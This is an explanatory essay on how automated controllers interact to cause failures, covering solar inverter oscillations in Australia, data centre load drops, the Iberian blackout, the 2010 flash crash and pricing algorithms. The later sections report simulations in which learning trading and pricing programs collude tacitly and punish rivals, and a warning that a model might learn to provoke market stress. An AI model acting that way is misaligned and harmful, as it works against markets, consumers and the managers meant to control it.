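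AEMO's *Power System Limitations in North Western Victoria* (2019) gives the reason. Detailed simulations of the whole region showed that a fault on a single line, which a grid must always be able to withstand, would set all five farms oscillating, with larger and longer-lasting swings than the rules allowed. Each farm's response to the fault made the others' responses worse.

The simulations also showed that switching off some of the inverters reduced the oscillations, but lowering each farm's output with all its inverters running did not. In the example above, too, the danger depends on how many inverters respond to the voltage, not on how much power they carry. If each farm in the example switched off half its inverters, the overshoot would fall from 150% to 25% and the voltage would settle. The operator allowed the real farms to keep half their inverters running.

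On 30 November and 1 December 2019, the operator and the local network companies switched equipment in the real grid and saw the oscillations the model had predicted. The tests also suggested that more inverters might have to stay off.

Oscillations had occurred in the region before. AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025) dates the first incident to 2018, when a nearby 220-kilovolt circuit disconnected and the voltage swung at 8 Hz. Cheng and colleagues give the frequency as 7 Hz and mention a similar oscillation in 2015.

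All five farms had been separately authorised to connect, but the approvals had not tested in enough detail how they would behave together. pv magazine's *Collaborative digital fixes for the energy transition* (2020) attributes the problem to the amount of solar generation added without detailed modelling of the wider area, and says the 2020 connection process would have caught it. The operator wrote in 2019 that the causes were only then becoming apparent, thanks to more advanced models.

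The farms' owners claimed the restrictions cost them a million Australian dollars in revenue a day. About 45 other wind and solar projects stalled because the operator could not assess them until it had a stable model of the existing system to add them to.

All five farms used inverters from the German manufacturer SMA, which developed new control software for them. Cheng and colleagues report that the software changed the phase-locked loop's settings and added a fast loop to adjust reactive current. The operator provisionally lifted the limits on 24 April 2020 after a week of tests, which AEMO's *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020) describes.

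Having a single manufacturer helped, because one company could retune all five farms to work together. A mobile network operator using xApps from competing vendors has no single company that can do this. But a shared design also tends to produce correlated behaviour, which may have contributed to the problem. The evidence for this is mixed, since generators in the region responded differently to the oscillation in simulations, and some mattered much more than others.

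### A second oscillation

On 20 August 2020, four months after the repair, a fault disconnected another 220-kilovolt line and the region's voltage began to swing at about 19 Hz. Similar oscillations, mostly near 17 Hz, recurred, sometimes without an obvious disturbance. At Red Cliffs, an important substation, they never exceeded 2.2% of the voltage from peak to peak. One episode in November 2021 lasted about 37 minutes, according to AEMO's *West Murray Zone power system oscillations*.

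Operators had trouble seeing these swings. AEMO's *PMU Cost Benefit Analysis for NSW region* (2022) argued for faster measuring equipment, saying the control room was "flying blind" without it. An important clue came later, when AEMO's *West Murray Zone power system oscillations March 2023 update* (2023) reported that the start of an oscillation was partly correlated with changes in sunlight.

### Testing a device without opening its software

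Manufacturers give the operator black-box simulation models of their inverters, so engineers can run the models but not read their code. To find the cause of the 17 Hz oscillations, the operator and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory used a test that doesn't require the code.

The test measures impedance, the ratio of a change in voltage to the resulting change in current. An engineer applies a small ripple at one frequency to the inverter's terminals, measures the response, and repeats this over a range of frequencies. The engineer then measures the impedance of the grid, including every other solar farm connected to it, from the same connection point.

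Together, the two sets of measurements show whether a small ripple will die out. A voltage ripple V changes the inverter's current by V/Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the inverter's impedance. This current passes through the grid's impedance, Z_g, and changes the voltage by −V × Z_g/Zᵢ. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the ripple by −L, where

L = Z_g / Zᵢ.

Impedance describes the timing of a response as well as its size, so L does too. The ripple is dangerous at frequencies where it returns in step with itself, which makes L a negative number. If L is −0.8 at 17 Hz, each trip returns 80% of the ripple, so it dies out. If the grid weakens and its impedance rises by half, L becomes −1.2 and the ripple grows by 20% on each trip.

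That is the simplest case. In general, engineers apply the Nyquist criterion by plotting L for all frequencies as a curve and checking whether the curve circles the point −1. If the grid's impedance is smaller than the inverter's at every frequency, then by the small-gain theorem no ripple can grow, whatever its timing.

AEMO first tested three solar farms one at a time on a simple model of a grid. In weak sunlight, each had a poorly controlled tendency to oscillate near 17 Hz and became unstable when the short-circuit ratio was 2.5 or less. The real grid was considerably stronger than that at all three sites, so these tests could not explain the oscillations, and a connection study of the same kind would have passed all three farms.

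The engineers then added farm 3, which had the weakest connection, to a model of the whole region. The farm was in weak sunlight in every case below.

| Farms 1 and 2 | Oscillation near 17 Hz |
|---|---|
| Both in strong sunlight | Dies out |
| Both disconnected | Dies out slowly |
| One in weak sunlight, the other disconnected | Does not die out |
| Both in weak sunlight | Does not die out, and is the least stable case |

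Farm 3's neighbours stabilised it when the sun was strong and destabilised it when the sun was weak. A change in the weather could therefore make a safe combination unsafe even if nobody changed a setting. The neighbours affected farm 3 by altering the grid impedance there at frequencies other than the normal 50 Hz. The short-circuit ratio does not reflect these changes because it describes the grid only at 50 Hz.

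This second oscillation was partly an ordinary fault in one plant. It occurred only when farm 3 was running in weak sunlight, and disconnecting either neighbour would not have removed the risk. Engineers therefore revised the controls at farm 3. In the model, the oscillation then died out even with all three farms in weak sunlight, and AEMO reported in 2025 that the new controls were working as expected on the real grid.

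### What an impedance test misses

An impedance measurement applies only to the conditions in which engineers made it. In the West Murray study, they varied the farms' real and reactive power, the sunlight, which farms were connected and which lines were out of service. If each of three farms can be in strong sunlight, in weak sunlight or disconnected, there are 27 combinations. For ten farms, there are 59,049 combinations, not counting line outages.

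A complete test is also too large for a real network. With n devices, engineers need a table of at least n × n impedances at each frequency, and 2n × 2n for slow oscillations like these, so 20 solar farms would require a 40 × 40 table. The laboratory's engineers instead tested one farm at a time while the others stayed connected in the model. This is much quicker, but it works only if the combined model is stable, because they cannot measure a small ripple on a grid that is already oscillating. They therefore scanned the grid with farm 3 running stably, then combined the result with a separate scan of farm 3 in weak sunlight.

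The results also depend on the accuracy of the models. Cheng and colleagues describe three oscillations in 2017 at wind farms in southern Texas. Engineers had already studied the farms for this risk and fitted them with controllers to suppress such oscillations. The problem arose partly because the models were inaccurate, and it took a year to reproduce it in simulation and design an acceptable solution.

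Planners must also decide which devices to test. Before installing new equipment on a line in Minnesota, planners checked whether it would disturb nearby gas turbines and found little risk, but they assumed that the wind turbines there were immune. In October 2007, routine switching left the wind farm connected through that line. Within about 0.3 seconds, the current rose from under 100 amperes to around 1,000, damaging some of the wind turbines.

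Finally, the test describes responses only to small disturbances. A severe fault can make a device switch to a different mode or disconnect, and its impedance in normal operation does not predict when this will happen.

### New rules for connecting generators

Australia already had rules on system strength when the West Murray farms had problems. A September 2017 AEMC rule required new generators to "do no harm" by offsetting any reduction they caused in local system strength. If the operator found a shortfall, the local transmission company had to correct it. In December 2019 the operator declared a shortfall at Red Cliffs, partly because existing plants there had not been required to offset their effects.

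These rules treated the current that flows during a fault as a stand-in for system strength. They were also slow, because a transmission company did not have to act until the operator had identified a shortfall. Many developers planned to meet their own obligation with a synchronous condenser, a spinning machine that steadies the voltage without generating power. The AEMC warned that many separate, privately run condensers made the grid more complicated to operate and could create new security risks. Developers could have shared the work, but their financing and timetables made this unlikely.

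In October 2020, AEMC recommended three changes:

- Transmission companies should provide enough system strength for the generators they expect, before a shortfall appears.
- New generators should meet technical standards that limit how much system strength they need.
- A new generator in an area with this advance provision should choose between paying a charge towards it and dealing with its own effects.

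On 21 October 2021, the commission made the rule that resulted from this work. Most of its provisions took effect on 1 December 2022 and 15 March 2023, according to AEMC's *Notice under National Electricity Law* (2021).

Strengthening the grid reduces the effective gain of every inverter on it at once, without anyone needing to know the others' settings. The Gao-Rexford conditions for internet routing similarly work without a central review of everyone's policies, but grid strengthening has no comparable proof. The 17 Hz study showed that a grid can look strong by the usual measure and still be weak at another frequency because of neighbouring inverters. AEMO considers it feasible to catch such cases with impedance scans when new plants apply to connect.

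### Data centres that counted to three

Equipment that consumes power can also react to voltage. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a part that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed in the eastern United States, and nearby data centres cut their demand by about 1,500 megawatts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, examined the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The review does not name the state, but Stradford's *Large Data Center Load Loss* (2025) places the event in Virginia.

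When a line has a fault, protective equipment disconnects it and then tries to reconnect it, since many faults are brief. The equipment on this line was set to try three times at each end. The fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit and dropped the voltage again, to between 25% and 40% of normal. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection worked correctly every time.

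Data centres switch to backup power during a voltage dip to protect their computers. With most battery systems, they return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some data centres also count the dips, typically moving to backup power after three in one minute and staying there until somebody reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach.

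The next table uses the times in NERC's review. The last column, which is not in the review, shows how many dips a counter with a one-minute memory would have recorded.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Original fault | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | First attempt, both ends together | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | Second attempt, end A | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | Second attempt, end B | 4 |
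| 5 | 76.2 | Third attempt, end A | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | Third attempt, end B | 2 |

About 1,260 megawatts of load dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counters. The third attempt at each end of the line came just over a minute after the second. If the second attempts had also come at least a minute after the first, the count would never have reached three. Like route flap damping on the internet, the counters responded to another system's normal handling of a single failure as if it were repeated failure.

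The reconnection equipment and the counters were coupled in a way that neither side had planned for, but no feedback loop sustained the event. The data centres' departures were correlated because they counted the same dips, and nothing in NERC's account suggests that one centre's switch to backup power triggered another's. Losing so much demand raised the voltage to 7% above normal, and the frequency rose slightly for about four minutes. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it. If a larger loss raised the voltage far enough to make other equipment disconnect, the effects could become self-reinforcing.

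A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when a fault in Ashburn, Virginia, led data centres to drop more than 3,000 megawatts of demand, about 3% of the regional grid's total. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by the data centre engineer Shalin Savalia, reports that the drop did not harm the grid's reliability. Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong, and blames the industry for copying the same designs from campus to campus without coordinating them with the grid.

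### What NERC has required since

NERC has so far required grid companies to report on the problem more than to fix it. It issued a first alert with recommendations in September 2025, and the replies showed that companies generally lacked adequate ways to manage the risks. On 4 May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level, only the third in its history according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

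NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven "essential actions". Among other things, grid companies should:

- collect the settings of data centres' backup and protection systems, and use them in their models;
- find faults that could make many data centres disconnect together;
- test new data centres with their computers running, if possible with the voltage 10% above and below normal;
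- install recorders that capture how data centres behave during a disturbance.

The alert also asks planners to repeat their studies when a site changes its settings or converts from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. One-off approval does not account for changes in a data centre's behaviour after it has connected.

The essential actions are voluntary despite their name, and companies face no penalty for leaving them undone. They did have to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. The report meant answering 33 questions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert went to grid companies and not to data centres, which were not yet a registered category under NERC's rules. Under its draft criteria, NERC would register sites that draw at least 20 megawatts, connect at 60 kilovolts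 or more and contain over one megawatt of computing equipment.

Binding rules are coming. Savalia reports that on 16 July 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit reliability standards for such sites by 31 December 2026. Texas has moved faster and, from 1 August 2026, requires large consumers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

### How far voltage control explains the Iberian blackout

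On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The collapse took about 90 seconds. According to Digital Substation, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel on 20 March 2026.

The panel found that the Iberian blackout had many interacting causes: oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how operators and plants regulated voltage, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections in Spain, and uneven abilities to stabilise the grid (ENTSO-E, 2026). It did not give these causes equal weight. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel as calling ineffective voltage control in the Spanish system the "key phenomenon", so the blackout may be less like a much larger West Murray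 than the list of causes suggests.

The solar farms in West Murray, Australia, responded to the voltage in ways that made one another's swings worse, while in Spain the available controls did not hold the voltage down. These problems are close to opposites, so lowering the controllers' gains would help with the first and could worsen the second.

Interaction matters more in explaining how the failure spread. A generator disconnects to protect itself when the voltage is too high. If it had been absorbing reactive power, which helps hold the voltage down, its disconnection raises the voltage further and can cause the next generator to disconnect. Each disconnection is locally rational, but together they form a positive feedback loop. The panel's emphasis on excessive voltage and disconnecting generators fits this pattern.

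The panel also calculated that Spain and Portugal would have lost step with the rest of the European grid even with much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, although many commentators had blamed a shortage of it. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, rejected the idea that renewable energy itself was at fault. Interacting controls account for part of the blackout, mainly its speed and extent, but the panel's main finding was a lack of effective voltage control. West Murray is the clearer case of emergent coupling, because engineers there reproduced the interaction and the oscillations stopped after they changed the controllers.

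## Trading algorithms and the flash crash of May 2010

When trading firms stop buying in a falling market, fewer buyers have to absorb the same selling, much as a generator that disconnects to protect itself makes the job harder for those still running. Trading firms pulled back in this way in the United States within a few minutes on 6 May 2010. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 3.9% at 2:42 pm Eastern time. Five minutes later it had lost another 573 points and was 9.16% below the previous day's close.

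Most prices had recovered by 3 pm, and no economic news explained either the fall or the recovery. Some shares swung far more than the index. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, for example, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 pm to one cent at 2:49 pm and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

### A selling program that followed volume

In October 2010, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash. Their account begins at 2:32 pm, when the fund company Waddell & Reed started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, so selling them is a quick way to protect a portfolio against a general fall in shares.

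The company used an automated program that was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the joint report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. A rule based on volume is locally rational, since a busy market can usually absorb a large order with less effect on the price. But it assumes that high volume means many willing buyers.

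The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long. They soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. The joint report found that in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 pm, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 contracts to their combined holdings. As CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) summarised the report, the selling program responded to the rise in volume by sending more sell orders. The loop had three steps:

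1. The program sells contracts, some of them to high-frequency traders.
2. Those traders pass the contracts among themselves, which raises the volume.
3. The higher volume raises the program's target for the next minute, so it sells more.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this loop could be. It is an illustration and does not come from the joint report. Let V be the volume in one minute, B the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and m the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, including its own sale. The next minute's volume is

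B + 0.09mV.

| Trades per contract sold (m) | Loop multiplier (0.09m) | Where volume settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 times B |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8 times B |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 times B |
| 12 | 1.08 | It never settles |

The feedback is positive however many times each contract changes hands, but volume grows without limit only if that number exceeds 11 within about a minute. The real number is unknown, and fear was also increasing trading unrelated to the program.

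In a second feedback loop, buyers withdrew as the price fell, so each further sale lowered it more. By 2:45:28 pm, buyers had orders waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. A program with a minimum price would have slowed or stopped at this point, but this one had none.

### What each firm could see

The E-mini market is unusually transparent. Anyone can see the price and size of every trade and the orders waiting at ten price levels on either side of the last trade, but not who placed them. The table shows how this affected the firms involved.

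| Firm | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed | Its whole order and the market's recent volume | How much of that volume was the resale of its own contracts |
| High-frequency traders | Prices, trades and waiting orders | Who was selling, or how much the seller still planned to sell |
| CME Group, the exchange | The account behind every futures order | Orders that the selling program had yet to send |

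A high-frequency trader reselling contracts quickly did not know that a program elsewhere would respond to the extra volume by selling more. Waddell & Reed knew its program's rule, but could not tell from the volume figures that traders were passing the same contracts among themselves.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at CME Group stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. It takes effect when a chain of waiting orders would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause, firms could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price, as it does each morning. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

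Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 as prices recovered. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that regulators found one firm that sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51 pm. If those times mark the start and end of the order, the program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause and more than 7,000 a minute after it. The market fell before the pause and rose after it, even though the program was selling faster, so the number of buyers must have mattered at least as much as the program's speed.

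This suggests that the pause worked by giving buyers time to return. It could hardly have slowed the program, because five seconds without trades barely change a count taken over a minute. CME Group credits the pause with the recovery, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause in the data traders were receiving. Reports of some trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling those reports as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards.

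Traders who saw contradictory prices may have withdrawn until they knew which were out of date. However, heavy trading could also have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call their findings on this point preliminary.

### Did high-frequency traders make it worse?

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it to find out what the fastest firms did. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders because these traded most often while keeping their holdings small. They classified about 189 slower accounts with similar habits as market makers.

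Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers could have absorbed the order. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. While prices were falling, sales by investors reducing their holdings exceeded purchases by investors increasing theirs by 33,944 contracts. Traders who moved in and out of positions more slowly took most of the difference. Many of them were probably buying futures while selling shares.

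The researchers then compared the high-frequency traders' purchases and sales with price changes, second by second. This relation did not change significantly for high-frequency traders as prices fell, but it did for market makers. Just before the pause, however, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price fell sharply.

Kirilenko and colleagues therefore offer little evidence that high-frequency traders panicked or changed strategy. But traders behaving normally can still keep a loop going, as the routers in BAD GADGET do. These firms habitually took the last contracts on offer at a price just before the price moved. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of purchases that filled a waiting sell order, but nearly 58% of the last hundred such purchases before the price rose. The pattern was similar when prices fell, so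 a slower firm with buy orders waiting at the old price had good reason to withdraw them in a fast market.

The trade records omit orders that ended without a trade, so they cannot answer the most interesting question, whether high-frequency traders cancelled buy orders as liquidity disappeared. The study and the joint report are also not fully independent, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study.

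### The exchange's objection

CME Group (2010) disputed the attention given to one customer. It pointed out that the customer's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, that the customer sold more than half of them while prices were rising, and that the customer accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

These figures are consistent with the joint report. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current trading fell whenever volume rose. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the program would make only 4.5% of the sales in the busier minute, and its selling would not increase until the minute after that.

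A share of total sales is also a poor measure of selling pressure when firms pass contracts back and forth. If one investor sells 1,000 contracts and other firms then resell them nine times, the investor accounts for only a tenth of the sales but supplied all the contracts. Net selling is a better measure. The program's 35,000 contracts roughly equalled the 33,944-contract gap between investors' sales and purchases during the fall. If everyone else had traded as they did, there would have been almost no gap without the program.

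The exchange's stronger point is that nobody else knew how large the order was. Traders responded to falling prices and a shortage of buyers, both of which stemmed from events in Europe earlier in the day. The joint report also describes a market under stress before 2:32 pm, so it does not attribute the crash to the program alone.

Sources disagree even on how the program traded. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never sent orders that would execute immediately and only waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained Waddell & Reed's records, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which take the best price available at once.

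### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, CFTC (2015) announced US charges against Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, alleging that his conduct had also contributed to the conditions behind the crash. The alleged offence was spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's complaint describes a program that usually kept four to six very large sell orders in the market at once, each one price level from the next, so that other traders would see far more selling interest than really existed.

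On 6 May, one run of this program lasted from 12:17 to 2:40 pm Eastern time, according to the criminal complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*. The program's orders made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders for E-minis, the price fell 3.61% during the run, and Sarao made about $879,000 that day. Hedgeweek puts the value of the false orders at between $170 million and just over $200 million.

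Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. CFTC (2016) reported a settlement with more than $38 million in penalties, in which he admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May. A judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention after he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

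Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. Terrence Hendershott, the government's expert, claimed only that Sarao's program contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders that regulators had linked to the loss of buyers (quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*). Sarao switched the program off a minute or two before the steepest fall began, and removing false sell orders should, if anything, have supported the price.

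Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao had caused the crash, using the full record of waiting orders at millisecond intervals. They confirmed that sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one. On the days they studied, order imbalances that far from the current price had almost no relation to later price changes. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the joint report's explanation fitted the data. They could not rule out that some firms' programs had treated the distant orders as a warning signal and withdrawn from the market, because those firms keep their programs secret.

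### When the links between markets break

According to the joint report, the selling spread from futures to shares through arbitrage. E-minis and SPY follow the same index, so their prices should stay close together. When E-minis become cheaper relative to SPY, arbitrageurs buy them and sell SPY or the underlying shares, which closes the gap and carries the selling into the stock market.

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link failed when it was most needed. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in all the others. If they stop, the seller meets only local buyers, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them. The coupling that spread the selling across markets had also been dividing it among more buyers.

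INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that prices for the same stocks diverged across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The order of events fits their explanation, but whatever made the arbitrageurs withdraw could also have driven down prices directly.

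This account can be combined with the joint report's. A large seller needs many buyers, and needs them more urgently if its program speeds up, so a broken link does the most damage then.

### Price bands and trading halts

The American stock market already had a rule that stopped all trading if the Dow fell 10%, but the index had fallen only 9.16%. A committee advising the two regulators later made 14 recommendations, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, and supported extending the temporary measures that exchanges had introduced after the crash. One of these measures paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

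In 2013, exchanges began replacing these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies, and forbids trades outside it. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. For a share averaging $40, the band would run from $38 to $42, so nobody could have sold Accenture shares for a cent. Such trades had been possible because some firms met their obligation to quote prices by posting "stub quotes", offers to buy at a cent that they never expected anyone to accept. The SEC banned stub quotes in late 2010.

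Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting trading across the whole market. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The main indices fell far enough on 6 May 2010 that the new rule would have triggered the first halt.

Price bands limit each share's price movement without anyone having to know its cause. They apply to each share separately, but programs trade many shares together.

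### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in Asia and Europe. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange started trading late. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Most exchange-traded products are funds whose shares trade like those of a company.

The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Trading halts interfere with this. Suppose a fund holds one share in each of ten companies, all of which closed at $10 the day before, so the fund was worth $100. In the morning, seven trade at $9.50 and three are halted. If the halted shares are worth between $8 and $10 each, the fund is worth between $90.50 and $96.50. An arbitrageur who buys it at $91 cannot be sure of a profit and cannot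 sell the three halted shares to remove the risk, so it is sensible to wait for a much lower price.

If many arbitrageurs wait, the fund's price falls to the edge of its own band, and trading in the fund is halted too. Traders who use the fund to offset other risks then lose that price as well. On 24 August, some large funds traded more than a fifth below the value of their holdings, and some were halted several times because their prices jumped again after each pause.

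The bands worked as designed for each security, but together they broke the link between fund prices and share prices, the same link that Menkveld and Yueshen consider the weak point in 2010. The effect resembles route flap damping, in which routers disturbed one another by protecting themselves. A halt gives buyers time to return, as it did in 2010, but this helps only if they can still work out what the halted security is worth. Exchanges later changed the procedure for restarting trading so that a pause continues if the main exchange for a share cannot yet match buyers with sellers.

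### Evidence on AI trading systems

The programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. A later crash involved software that responded to text. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. This was at least partly correlated behaviour, since many traders and programs responded to the same message, whether or not their sales then provoked more selling.

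Researchers rely mostly on simulations to study systems that learn their own trading strategies. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, published in April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without its managers intending this. Neither warning describes a crash that such models have caused.

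*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several programs with private information about an asset's value learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. They came to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition, although they exchanged no messages and nobody had told them to cooperate. In some conditions they learned to punish aggressive trading, which they inferred from the price. In others, each program stopped trying aggressive strategies too soon, after a few bad results. Learning algorithms that set retail prices can also raise profits in this way. In the simulated market, the programs' caution made the price less informative and left others less opportunity to trade.

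*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve, tested language models in a laboratory experiment on herding, the tendency to copy earlier traders and ignore one's own information. The models relied on their private information more than human participants had, though they could be led to herd by instructions to maximise profit. Less herding would weaken one cause of bubbles and crashes. But each participant in the experiment received its own information, whereas firms that use the same model to read the same news may reach the same conclusion without copying anyone.

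## Pricing algorithms that learn from each other's prices

Online shops have no trading halts, so two programs that push a price up can keep doing so until a person notices. In April 2011, a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, a post by the biologist Michael Eisen, reports that used copies started at $35.54 when he first looked at the listing. He followed two sellers' prices daily and worked out their rules. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates his post to 22 April.

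Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Nobody recorded where the climb began. The table assumes a starting price of $100.

| Full rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
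| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

Each rule made sense for the seller using it. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own a copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and charged more to cover buying the book elsewhere. If either seller had kept its price fixed, the other would have adjusted once and stopped. Prices could keep climbing only if the product of the two factors exceeded 1, much as the small-gain theorem for inverters would suggest. Given profnath's rule, prices would have kept rising even if bordeebook had charged only 0.2% more than profnath.

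On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Under the same rules, the price would have returned to its peak in about 51 rounds.

Eisen could work out these rules from a few days of prices because the rules never changed. A learning program keeps revising its own rule, based partly on its rival's prices.

### Q-learning in a simulated market

Q-learning is a simple way for a program to learn the value of actions by trial. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q, for each action in each situation. The entry estimates the total profit from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each action, the program updates one entry:

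new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old entry is 10, the latest profit is 1 and the best entry in the next situation is also 10. The new entry is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (1 + 0.95 × 10) = 10.075.

The program usually takes the action with the highest entry. It sometimes explores by acting at random, because it learns about an action only by taking it.

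Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 situations, and each program's table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The programs exchanged no messages, started with no knowledge of the market and were not told to cooperate.

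At first the programs chose entirely at random, and they explored less as time passed. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm at the end, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if the firms priced as a single monopolist. A gain of 0 is the competitive result and a gain of 1 is full monopoly.

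The gain ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. The next table shows how the gain changed when the researchers varied the market.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, demand varying at random | 70–80% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One firm entering and leaving at random | below 60% |

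To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example by about 13% from a starting price of 1.78. In most cases, both prices returned to their starting levels within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases.

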